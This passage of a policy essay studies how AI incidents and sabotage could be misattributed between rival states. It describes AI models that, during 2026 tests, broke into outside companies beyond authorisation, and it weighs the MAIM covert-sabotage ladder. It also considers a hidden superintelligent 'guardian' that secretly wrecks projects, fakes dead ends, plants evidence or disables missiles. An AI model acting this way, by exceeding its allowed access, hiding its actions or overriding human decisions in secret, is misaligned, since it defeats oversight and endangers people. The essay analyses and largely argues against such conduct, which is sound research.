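| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Not on record | About eight months |
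| Meta | Not on record | Not on record | Not on record |
| Google | May | Not on record | About four months |

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta did not name the victim in its statement, which Huo (2026) called brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

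There is no record of any victim suspecting a state. The victims that noticed nothing had no reason to suspect anyone, and Hugging Face had good evidence that it was dealing with an AI agent. None of the disclosures describes an intrusion into a military network or one during a confrontation between states. The incidents are therefore good evidence that intrusions by AI models can go unnoticed, but they provide almost no evidence of how a frightened government would respond to one it noticed.

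Some of the circumstances would be easy to misread in a crisis. One of the companies that Anthropic's models attacked had the same name as the fictional target in the test. Another was a security firm that the model had no information about until the firm's scanner ran the model's software. Investigators often ask who would want to attack a particular victim, but that question had no useful answer here.

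The same testing firm, Irregular, had also worked with Anthropic, Meta and Google in all three cases, a link that outsiders could not see. Willison noted that a Meta spokesperson said an error in Irregular's setup had given the model internet access. Anthropic also blamed a misconfiguration, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A government that saw several companies hacked within a few months, without knowing about Irregular, could easily have suspected a campaign.

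### When the owner explains

All of these sources became known because the owner admitted responsibility. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, so without the first admission the others might have come much later or not at all. Hugging Face might eventually have identified the source without help, because its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, but the organizations that had noticed nothing could not have done so.

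Admitting these intrusions had fairly mild consequences. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, although it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. After an attack like the one in RAND's exercise, an owner could face prosecution and enormous claims for damages. A government owner would also have to admit to a rival that it had lost control of a weapon-like system, and reveal what that system could do. These are much stronger reasons for secrecy than the United States had when it withheld its recordings of K-129.

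A sincere explanation can also change. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew part of that account. After rerunning the models with edited evidence, it concluded that they had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

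Anthropic's first explanation was partly wrong, even though it had the full records and every chance to question the models. If a government corrected its account in the same way, a hostile rival could easily take the correction as proof that the first account was a lie. The models had not tried to hide what they did, which Anthropic counted in their favor. An AI that hid its actions would leave its owner with worse records, so its owner's explanation would be less reliable.

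In one more case, an accident could have looked like an act of state. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the testers in this case had deliberately given the model internet access. Nobody in the British government had ordered the actions, but a foreign victim who traced them to their source would have found a government agency running a hacking test, and would have had to take the agency's word that they were unauthorized.

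## Failures in AI projects between rival powers

The companies that AI models broke into in 2026 could search their records for an intruder, but a government whose own AI project fails may have only a stalled computation or a disappointing model to examine. Since March 2025, strategists have been debating a proposal that rival powers deter each other by threatening to cause such failures, partly by methods that would look like ordinary bad luck.

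### How AI projects fail without anyone's help

A developer trains a frontier model by running one calculation on thousands of specialized chips, usually for weeks or months. The chips work in step, so a single faulty one can stop the rest. Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives unusually full figures. Over 54 days, a run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware. The software kept saving its progress, so the chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Developers have since become better at recovering. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported in 2025 that a three-month run on 9,600 chips lost only 3 percent of its time.

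A saboteur could not hide much damage among these stoppages. Suppose a hacker had made Meta's chips fail 10 percent more often. If failures are independent and the owners know the normal rate, the excess would take about seven weeks to stand out from chance (two standard deviations), and the run would lose less than one percent of its training time. A hacker who doubled the failures might delay the run by about a week, but the owners would notice within a day or so. On a cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip, even the 10 percent increase would show up in eight or nine days, because a change in the rate is easier to detect when there are more failures to count. In practice, the owners of a new type of chip don't know its normal rate, and one bad batch could produce the same excess, as at Natanz. They would still know that something was wrong before it did much harm.

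Errors that don't stop the run are harder to catch. A chip sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta traced six of its 419 stoppages to this. In their 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google's engineers expected such errors to affect training every week or two. They found the faulty chips by making the calculation exactly repeatable and running parts of it again. If the second run gives a different answer, a chip caused an error. The owners of an exploded missile can't get this kind of evidence, because they can't launch the same missile twice. But a repeat that gives the same answer rules out only a chip error. If somebody has tampered with the training data or the program, the calculation will reproduce the damage every time.

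A training run can also finish without a fault and produce a weaker model than its developers hoped for. Developers rarely publish how often this happens, so there is no base rate to compare with the 10 percent for centrifuges. Likely causes include poor data, a design that worked only at small scale, and overoptimistic forecasts. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had delayed a model because it could not complete a successful training run on chips made by Huawei, another Chinese company, even with Huawei's engineers on site. New chips and immature software are enough to explain that. If the chips had been American, some officials in Beijing would probably have considered sabotage. Two weeks earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in chips it sold to China, and Nvidia had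 denied there were any.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose deterrence by sabotage. They fear that one state might build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that kept control of it could dominate the others, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals, they argue, would therefore rather disable the project than wait. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

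The ladder of attacks begins with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. Covert sabotage comes next. Bribed or blackmailed insiders might alter a model or its training data, and hackers might quietly degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to Stuxnet. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks such as missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

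The argument that MAIM deters states is that AI projects are hard to protect. A data center above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance has little reason to fund such a bid. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position, without a treaty.

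They also recommend measures to stop sabotage from growing into war. States should tell each other what steps they would take as a conflict escalates, build large data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They should also accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary customer services. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complies, which would protect its secrets. The powers might also share off-switches.

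Two of the recommendations conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be so well known that an attack "cannot be misread and cause needless escalation". They also want states to develop more covert cyberattacks, and they count it an advantage that training is unpredictable enough to hide such attacks and that some leave "few overt signs of intrusion". A victim can't read an attack correctly if the attacker has made it look like an accident. Common knowledge of the escalation ladder would, if anything, make this worse, because whenever a training run failed, its owners would know that a rival had announced its willingness to cause such a failure.

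Another proposal in the same paper could lead to failures that a foreign state really had caused on purpose. To stop smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced chips check their own location and shut down if they are in a forbidden country or stop receiving regular permission to run. A Chinese laboratory using smuggled chips might then lose part of its cluster in the middle of a run. Washington would regard the shutdown as the safeguard working as intended, while Beijing could reasonably call it sabotage. Laboratories that had bought their chips legally would begin to wonder whether theirs could be shut down too.

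### What a victim would know at each rung

| Rung | Example | Would the victim know it had been hit? | Would it know by whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages | Usually not | Seldom, even if it found the spyware |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run | Only if the disguise failed | Hardly ever at first |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling the cooling, deleting code | Yes for deleted code, perhaps not for a cooling fault | Not without a claim or a long inquiry |
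| Physical attack | Missile strike on a data center | Yes | Usually, unless the attacker used agents on the ground |
| Wider hostilities | Strikes on many data centers or other targets | Yes | Almost certainly |

In the paper, "overt" means that the damage is easy to see. The attacker may still be hidden, so a cyberattack on a cooling system can be overt on this ladder and covert in the sense that intelligence agencies use. Misidentification is therefore most dangerous in the middle of the ladder, where the victim knows that somebody has attacked a project it considers vital but may need weeks to find out who. An attacker that follows MAIM starts at the bottom and moves up one rung each time an attack falls short, so it will reach the middle before the rungs where its identity is plain.

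Spying can be mistaken for sabotage, because software that copies a laboratory's messages may also be able to alter its files. Acton has described the same difficulty with intrusions into nuclear networks. If a laboratory's security staff found a rival's spyware a month after a training run failed, most governments would probably suspect that the rival had caused the failure, even though it might only have been spying.

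### Whether a secret threat can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the early critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that "MAIM also doesn't depend on attribution". They argue that people who fault MAIM for lacking the clear attribution of nuclear deterrence are holding it to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so the victim has to know who attacked. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, and a state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever would cause the failure.

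A state can be deterred without knowing who the saboteur is, but it has to know what triggers the sabotage. In an example with invented figures, a state chooses between an all-out race for superintelligence, which costs 30 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and a restrained program, which costs 15 and is worth 50 if it succeeds. Each has a 60 percent chance of success if nobody interferes.

| What the state believes | Expected gain from racing | Expected gain from restraint | Better choice |
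|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sabotages anything | 30 | 15 | Race |
| Rivals ruin 40 percent of races and leave restrained programs alone | 6 | 15 | Restraint |
| Rivals ruin 40 percent of both | 6 | 3 | Race |

In the second row the threat works, even if the state has no idea who would carry it out. In the third row a racing program faces the same risk, but restraint no longer makes a program safe, so the threat fails. A restrained program also has ordinary failures, and if its owners mistake those for sabotage, they will believe they are in the third row when they are in the second.

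A saboteur that works in secret can't correct this belief, because it can't point to the projects it has spared. It also can't show that a particular failure was a punishment. While the engineers at Natanz blamed bad parts, they learned nothing about what their enemies would tolerate. Stuxnet may have slowed their program, but slowing a program is different from deterring it, and a skilled saboteur may have to choose between the two. In Vićić and colleagues' model, owners who expect hidden sabotage also learn to discount bad results and continue.

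Hendrycks and Khoja also describe the lower rungs as a form of communication. If other contact fails, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." A state can send that kind of message by shutting down a power plant and saying why, but making a model slightly worse at mathematics sends no message unless the state admits to it. It could admit this privately to spare the victim a public humiliation, but it would still give up the deniability that made covert sabotage attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this choice in their reply.

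### The critics on visibility, speed and escalation

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that a state may misjudge a rival's AI progress when deciding whether to attack. He expects spies to watch chips, computing power and data centers but miss advances in algorithms, which is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread over many laboratories. Spying can provoke a rival, especially since the same operation can steal the technology it is meant to monitor. A state might therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or it might sabotage a harmless project, such as China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

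That second error becomes more serious when combined with misattribution. The owners of the harmless project know they were not racing, so if they discover the sabotage they will not see it as enforcement of a rule. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their progress look slower than it is. A laboratory's announcement that its run had failed would then be hard to trust. A rival state might suspect a trick to avoid sabotage, while the laboratory's own government suspected the rival of causing the failure.

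The pace of AI development matters because investigating a failure takes time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, has argued that once AI systems do all the research on their successors, the decisive stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja, who summarize his argument, reply that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state whose run failed during that stage would have to choose a response in less time than the FBI took to find three teenage hackers in 1998, while believing that its rival was about to win. If the stage lasted months, the state could at least repeat the calculation and check its data.

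Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in an analysis for RAND, think that even a credible threat to wreck a rival's project might not deter the rival, because it would lose essentially as much by giving the project up. Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would not hurt a dedicated racer enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against a determined racer, since the racer would have to spend heavily on protection. Heavy protection is indeed expensive, but it also makes a project look more sinister from outside, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat it as confirmation of "belligerent intentions". A state that fortified its data centers only because it had mistaken a run of accidents for an attack would therefore appear to confirm such intentions.

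In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are more worried about who gets the blame. They think MAIM lacks some of the features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution. Advanced AI could copy another country's coding style and habits of operation, they write, and an attack might come from a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. The Russian officers who copied a North Korean program's build record in 2018 did this kind of imitation by hand, and Kaspersky needed four weeks to expose it. Better AI would also help investigators, as it helped Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is hard to say whether they or the forgers will gain more.

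Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the threat can be deterred. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a Chinese leader might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative policy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects and makes those projects hard to attack and hard to observe. They admit that this is risky but don't mention what it would do after an accident. If a data center burned, a government that had promised massive retaliation would be under pressure to name a culprit, and its secrecy would have left its rivals unable to show that they knew too little about the project to have attacked it.

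Hendrycks and Khoja's general answer is that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states would spy and prepare cyberattacks anyway, so a clear escalation ladder can only help. Much of this is fair. China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips, for example, did not depend on a theory of deterrence. But MAIM is also a proposal that states let each other know they are ready to degrade training runs, which probably leads governments to consider sabotage more likely even before a failure occurs. As in the earlier example of missile tests, when the evidence fits both sabotage and accident, a government's conclusion depends mostly on how likely it thought sabotage was beforehand.

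### When one false suspicion can start a race

How much a mistaken accusation matters depends on what the two states already want. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off cooperating than sabotaging each other, but whatever one state does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both sabotage. A false suspicion changes little in this model because each government would attack anyway.

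*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats the situation as closer to a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing against a restrained rival 3, racing against a racing rival 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. If p is the probability that the rival is restrained, the expected value of restraint is 4p and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better only when p is above two thirds. A state that is 80 percent sure of its rival's restraint holds back. If one of its training runs then fails for no known reason, and suspicion of sabotage lowers its confidence to 60 percent, it starts to race. The rival sees this and has good reason to race too.

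Katzke and Futerman's account seems to fit better when states think a race might kill everybody, since winning would then be worth little. Unexplained failures also do the most damage under this account, and the damage might go beyond racing. They argue that a nuclear power that feared a rival's superintelligence might strike first with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, believing it could keep the war limited.

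War games hint at how officials might lean. In Cyber Surprise, another exercise in the RAND series that included Robot Insurgency, participants favored acquiring or disrupting a rival's model. Stealing a model and quietly degrading one are on the same rung of the MAIM ladder, so participants favored the options that a victim would find hardest to interpret. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a sister exercise, in which participants who believed that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Like Robot Insurgency, these exercises don't show how the rival would explain its loss.

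### Data centers hit in the open

Attackers hit data centers openly in 2026. In March, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Strikes also hit data centers in Russia and Ukraine. In all three countries, nobody could mistake the damage for a software fault or an engineer's error, and the wars already under way made it clear who was responsible.

These attacks belong near the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, but no state got there by working up through the lower rungs. Data centers became targets, as other infrastructure did, after fighting had already begun. The attacks confirm MAIM's claim about how exposed data centers are. They are weak evidence of how a state at peace would react to the same strike, and no evidence about covert sabotage lower on the ladder, which would leave no public record if it succeeded. A government could have degraded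 a rival's training run in 2026 without outsiders hearing of it.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Earlier lines between the two countries had a poor record in crises. American and Soviet leaders used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. Washington and Beijing announced a presidential phone link in April 1998, but calls on it went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds that a separate line between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice, and that China did not use it during the 2022 Taiwan crisis or the 2023 balloon incident.

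American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries then went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI, until President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start another.

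On September 20 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal under discussion as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That week at the White House, the two presidents agreed to a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither quoted sentence defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the wider dialogue was to meet by November.

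On November 10, a week before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent described a separate agreement after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In early December, both presidents were publicly committed to the channel, but its working rules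 were still unpublished.

The channel could carry a denial of sabotage, but as Bessent has described it, each side would use it to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That suits a case like OpenAI's in July 2026, where the owner of an escaped model knows something that the victim doesn't. To get a denial, the state with the failed project would first have to ask, which would tell its main competitor that the project had failed and roughly when. Most governments would rather not ask, because the competitor would learn either that its sabotage had worked or, if it was innocent, that it was ahead.

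The answer would also be weak evidence, because an innocent government and a guilty one would both say no, as the exchanges over K-129 and the Safir rocket showed. An admission is more credible, since governments seldom confess to things they haven't done. The channel is therefore much better suited to admitting an accident than to denying involvement. Such an admission could prevent a good deal of harm if an AI had escaped and was attacking another country's power grid, which is the situation in which RAND's players wanted a line to Beijing.

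A few additions would make denials more useful. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow required each side to notify the other of signs of interference with its warning systems. A similar clause for AI would require each side to ask about suspected interference, so asking would no longer reveal how worried it was. Adding technical staff to the existing hotlines would also help, since they lack people who can judge what an AI incident means. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modeled on the two countries' talks about encounters between their ships and aircraft. Such meetings could also cover how often large training runs fail by themselves, which neither government has mentioned in public. Each side could give rough figures without revealing what its models can do, and a laboratory director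 could then reassure a minister worried about a failed run that the other side has similar failures.

Washington might also sincerely deny an intrusion that had happened. Private companies run the American AI projects, and a foreign service, a criminal group or an escaped AI could have entered a Chinese laboratory through an American company's computers without any official knowing. Bessent's counterpart would then have evidence of an intrusion from the United States and an American assurance that there had been none.

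## A hidden guardian that stops AI projects, compared with an open one

If a hidden guardian, a well-meaning superintelligent AI that stops dangerous projects in secret, sabotaged both American and Chinese projects, Washington and Beijing could each be left with a ruined project and a sincere denial from the other. An open guardian would announce itself and claim responsibility, which ought to keep the two governments from blaming each other, though it might frighten them in other ways.

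The physicist Max Tegmark describes both hidden and open AI guardians in *Life 3.0*, which sets out twelve scenarios for life with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes them. In the Protector God scenario, a nearly all-powerful AI intervenes only in ways that let people keep feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. In Benevolent Dictator, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In Gatekeeper, an AI has the narrower job of preventing anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary.

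A guardian that stops AI projects is essentially a Gatekeeper, and it could hide like the Protector God or rule openly like the Benevolent Dictator. Conn's summaries don't mention rival governments. Under a single world government, a hidden Gatekeeper would puzzle officials, but they would have no foreign power to blame. The following argument about rival states is reconstructed from the historical cases and the models of attribution. It is not Tegmark's, and its numbers are invented.

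### The argument against hiding

1. The guardian stops dangerous projects in two rival states, so programs that both governments consider vital fail for no known reason.
2. Some of the inquiries find signs of interference. In other cases the owners suspect it without finding any.
3. Nobody considers a hidden guardian, so the true cause isn't on the list of suspects.
4. The rival is on the list, usually at the top, because it has the motive, the skill and a record of hostility.
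5. One state retaliates against the other.
6. The other state knows it did nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and strikes back. The two are now really sabotaging each other, and each finds evidence that its suspicion was right.

This would be catalytic escalation by accident, and the party that set it off would be the one that least wanted it.

The historical cases support some of these steps much better than others. Investigators leave the true cause off their lists, and they turn to the rival first, as the Americans did with Iraq in 1998. But many failures never lead anyone to suspect a foreign state, and for about two years the managers at Natanz blamed their own staff. The evidence is weakest for the step to retaliation. Soviet admirals, North Korea's leader and Russian space officials all reportedly suspected the United States, and none is known to have retaliated. Iran probably did,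 but only after it had found a real worm.

A government in an AI race might be less patient, because it could believe that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. The risk also depends on how many projects the guardian stops. Suppose the owners suspect interference after one stop in five, blame the rival in 80 percent of those cases, and retaliate in a tenth of the cases where they blame it. Each stop then has a 1.6 percent chance of leading to retaliation, and over 40 stops the chance of at least one retaliation is about 48 percent. This calculation treats the stops as independent, which they wouldn't be. Repeated failures would make governments more suspicious, though a government that had held back ten times might be more likely to hold back again.

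### Why the evidence would keep pointing at the rival

Suppose a government's investigators have established that somebody interfered with a training run. They see about an 80 percent chance that it was the rival and about a 20 percent chance that it was somebody else, such as an employee, a criminal gang or a third country. They are unusually open-minded and also allow a one-in-a-million chance that it was a hidden guardian. If the traces they find are equally likely under all three explanations, then by Bayes' theorem these probabilities don't change, however much evidence of this kind they collect.

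Evidence that points to a superhuman intruder could make things worse. Suppose the investigators had put the probability that the rival was responsible at 80%, including 1 percentage point for the possibility that it has secretly built an AI that hacks far better than any known team. They then discover a method of intrusion that a superhuman attacker would be a thousand times more likely to use than an ordinary one.

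| Explanation | At the start | After traces that fit everyone | After a superhuman method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, by ordinary means | 79% | 79% | 7% |
| Rival, with a secret superhuman AI | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Somebody else | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Hidden guardian | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

The government's estimate of the probability that a guardian caused the failures has risen about ninetyfold but is still negligible, while its estimate for the rival has risen from 80 to 98 percent. Worse, the government now believes that its rival has the machine it feared. The more skillfully the guardian works, the more strongly the government suspects the rival.

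One in a million may be too low a starting estimate that an AI acted alone after 2026, when AI models that no government had sent broke into several companies. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises had a rogue AI among their suspects from the start. If investigators began with a 5 percent chance that an AI had acted alone, and reduced the other explanations proportionally, finding the same superhuman method would raise that chance to 83 percent and leave a 17 percent chance that the rival was responsible. They would probably imagine an escaped, dangerous machine rather than a kind one and ask which country had let it out, but they would be less likely to think the rival's government had ordered the intrusion.

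The best evidence in the rival's favor would be that its own projects were failing too. Suppose 5 of the 20 percentage points for "somebody else" belong to a third party that attacks both sides and has a 90 percent chance of causing a similar failure in the rival's program. If nobody is attacking the rival, it still has a 10 percent chance of a similar failure by accident. A government that learned for certain of one such failure would lower its estimate that the rival was responsible from 80 percent to 57 percent. A second failure would lower it to 16 percent.

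But each side hides its failures, and announcing one wouldn't prove it happened. A guilty rival would have a reason to invent a failure of its own. If the investigators thought a guilty rival would do this half the time, an unverified report of one failure would raise their suspicion from 80 percent to 88. To prove their failures were real, the two governments would have to let inspectors see the failed projects, which they would be least willing to do in a race.

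In the attribution model of Baliga and colleagues, a hidden guardian would cause extra false alarms between the two states, because evidence would sometimes point to a rival that had done nothing. A guardian that often stopped projects might cause the increase in false alarms that, in the earlier example, cut an alarm's reliability from 80 percent to 44 percent.

Governments that knew about the extra alarms would trust each alarm less and punish less often, which would help real saboteurs. But the model assumes that the defender knows how often its alarms are false, and it wouldn't know this if the guardian were hidden. A government that retaliates when it is more than 60 percent sure would keep treating every alarm as 80 percent reliable. Of every 100 retaliations, 56 would then hit an innocent rival, and the rival would learn that good behavior didn't protect it.

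### Whether a capable guardian could avoid suspicion

A defender of hiding the guardian can reply that this guardian is clumsy, and that a superintelligent one would see the danger and make each failure look like a scientific dead end. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects a hostile AI to do roughly this when it attacks other AIs. It would pass off a rival's collapse as a normal technical failure, and might corrupt research data to make the whole approach seem flawed. A well-meaning guardian could disguise its sabotage the same way.

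A. Nobody concedes that people might notice a pattern if advanced projects collapsed unusually often, but replies that a true superintelligence would predict this and remain undetectable. This reply assumes that a superintelligence could stay hidden, which is the claim it needs to prove. A. Nobody also predicts that researchers would not suspect an attack if they found no virus and no outside trigger. But the Soviet admirals and the head of Russia's space agency began to suspect the Americans without either kind of evidence.

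A false dead end is also harder to arrange than a crash. If a training method works, the guardian has to make it fail wherever anyone tries it, including in a student's small experiment in a third country. Fast16's makers faced a smaller version of this problem because they had to mislead only the computers on one network. A laboratory that repeated the work on a clean machine would learn that the dead end was false and that someone could fake one.

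A hidden guardian does harm even if its disguise is perfect. Iran fired people at Natanz, and the Soviet Union imprisoned British engineers over breakdowns at its power stations. Some governments might do far worse to scientists who failed at the country's most important project, and those scientists would be the guardian's victims, however good its intentions. A government that blames its scientists may also hire better ones and start again. One that suspects hidden distortion also has reason to continue, because in the model by Vićić and colleagues it discounts its bad results. Either way, the guardian has to stop the project again, and each new stop adds to the risk.

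Secrets of this kind have also come out. Outsiders found Stuxnet in 2010, after about three years, and worked out what Fast16 did some 21 years after its makers wrote it. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it would have to keep its secret for as long as it was stopping projects. If the secret came out, both governments would reinvestigate every old failure, and until they accepted that a guardian existed, each would again see the other as the most likely cause of them all.

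The guardian could instead act before a project matters, when nobody would think a setback worth investigating. It might steer a promising researcher into another job, or see that a grant application reached an unsympathetic reviewer. Governments don't go to war over setbacks like these, so this is probably the safest way to hide. But the earlier the guardian acts, the less it can know about which projects would become dangerous. Suppose one early project in 200 would become dangerous, and the guardian judges dangerous and harmless projects correctly 95 percent of the time. More than nine in ten of the projects it stopped would have been harmless. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about one in six would still have been harmless. This guardian would interfere in many lives, which is hard to reconcile with the Gatekeeper's aim of interfering as little as necessary.

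It could also wait until a government began to blame its rival and then clear the rival's name, perhaps by planting signs of a faulty cooling pump. This would be the reverse of the Olympic hack, in which Russian officers forged evidence to frame North Korea. If investigators saw through the forgery, they would naturally suspect the rival of planting it. Leaking true evidence, such as messages showing that the rival's officials were as surprised as anyone, would be safer, but governments tend to distrust leaks as convenient as these.

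As a last resort, the guardian could stop the retaliation by disabling the weapons. A state whose missiles stopped working during a crisis would probably conclude that its enemy had learned to disarm it. Ten American missiles once went off alert for no apparent reason, though not during a confrontation. At least one former officer came to believe that a hidden visitor had intervened to prevent a nuclear war.

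### The ten missiles at Malmstrom

On the morning of March 16, 1967, all ten nuclear missiles of Echo Flight, a group controlled from one underground post near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, went off alert within seconds of one another. NICAP's *The Malmstrom AFB UFO/Missile Incident*, a page by advocates of the visitor theory, quotes a message in which Strategic Air Command headquarters called this a "cause for grave concern".

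*Malmstrom Document* (Gamble, 1967), a secret report by the base's historian that the Air Force later declassified, describes the inquiry. Crews returned all ten missiles to alert without replacing any equipment. Data from the guidance systems suggested that a signal from outside them had caused the shutdown. The investigators ruled out the weather, the crew and switching operations on the commercial power lines. To check rumors of unidentified flying objects, they questioned a security team that had been inspecting nearby missile sites that morning. They also got a negative report from the radar squadron, and they declared the rumors disproven. They found no "logical cause". Gamble's account of the inquiry doesn't mention Soviet sabotage.

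Later tests identified the weak point. According to a 1969 Air Force history that Mendel quotes in *Malmstrom & Eagle Flight*, on a forum for skeptics, "an electronic noise pulse had shut down the flight" by upsetting the logic coupler, a component of the guidance and control system. The Air Force added filters to block such pulses, which let it protect the missiles even though it apparently never learned where this one had come from.

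The claim about a visitor comes mainly from Robert Salas, who was a missile officer at Malmstrom. He says that guards reported a glowing reddish-orange oval over the front gate just before the ten missiles under his control shut down, and that his superiors told him never to discuss it. The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (2025) reports that he still believes he witnessed an intergalactic intervention to stop nuclear war. But Salas wasn't at Echo Flight. He says his experience took place at Oscar Flight eight days later. Even *UFOs at Missile Base* (Hastings, 2025), a post by a leading supporter of the visitor theory, reproduces a letter in which Marik von Rennenkampff acknowledges that no public official document records a shutdown at Oscar Flight and suggests that secrecy agreements are the reason.

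Officials have since given two conflicting explanations. Pentagon investigators told the Journal that the Air Force had been secretly testing a generator that imitated the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and hadn't told the crews so that the Soviet Union wouldn't learn that a pulse could disable the missiles. Timothy Phillips, a former deputy director of the office that investigated, blamed a storm and a cascading transformer failure. According to the letter that Hastings reproduces, the 1967 records rule out the weather, and the only transformer failure they mention happened about six hours after the missiles went down. Gamble's report confirms both points. Mendel doubts that the Echo Flight shutdown was part of a test, because the engineers seem to have begun their pulse tests as a result of it. Another contributor to the discussion replied that the engineers might not have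 known about a very secret test.

A stray electrical pulse of unknown origin is still the best explanation for the missile shutdown, and nothing in the record requires a visitor. But if a hidden guardian had switched off the missiles, the record might look much the same. People who guessed the truth would have no better evidence than Salas has, and officials would be right not to believe them.

### What an open guardian would have to prove

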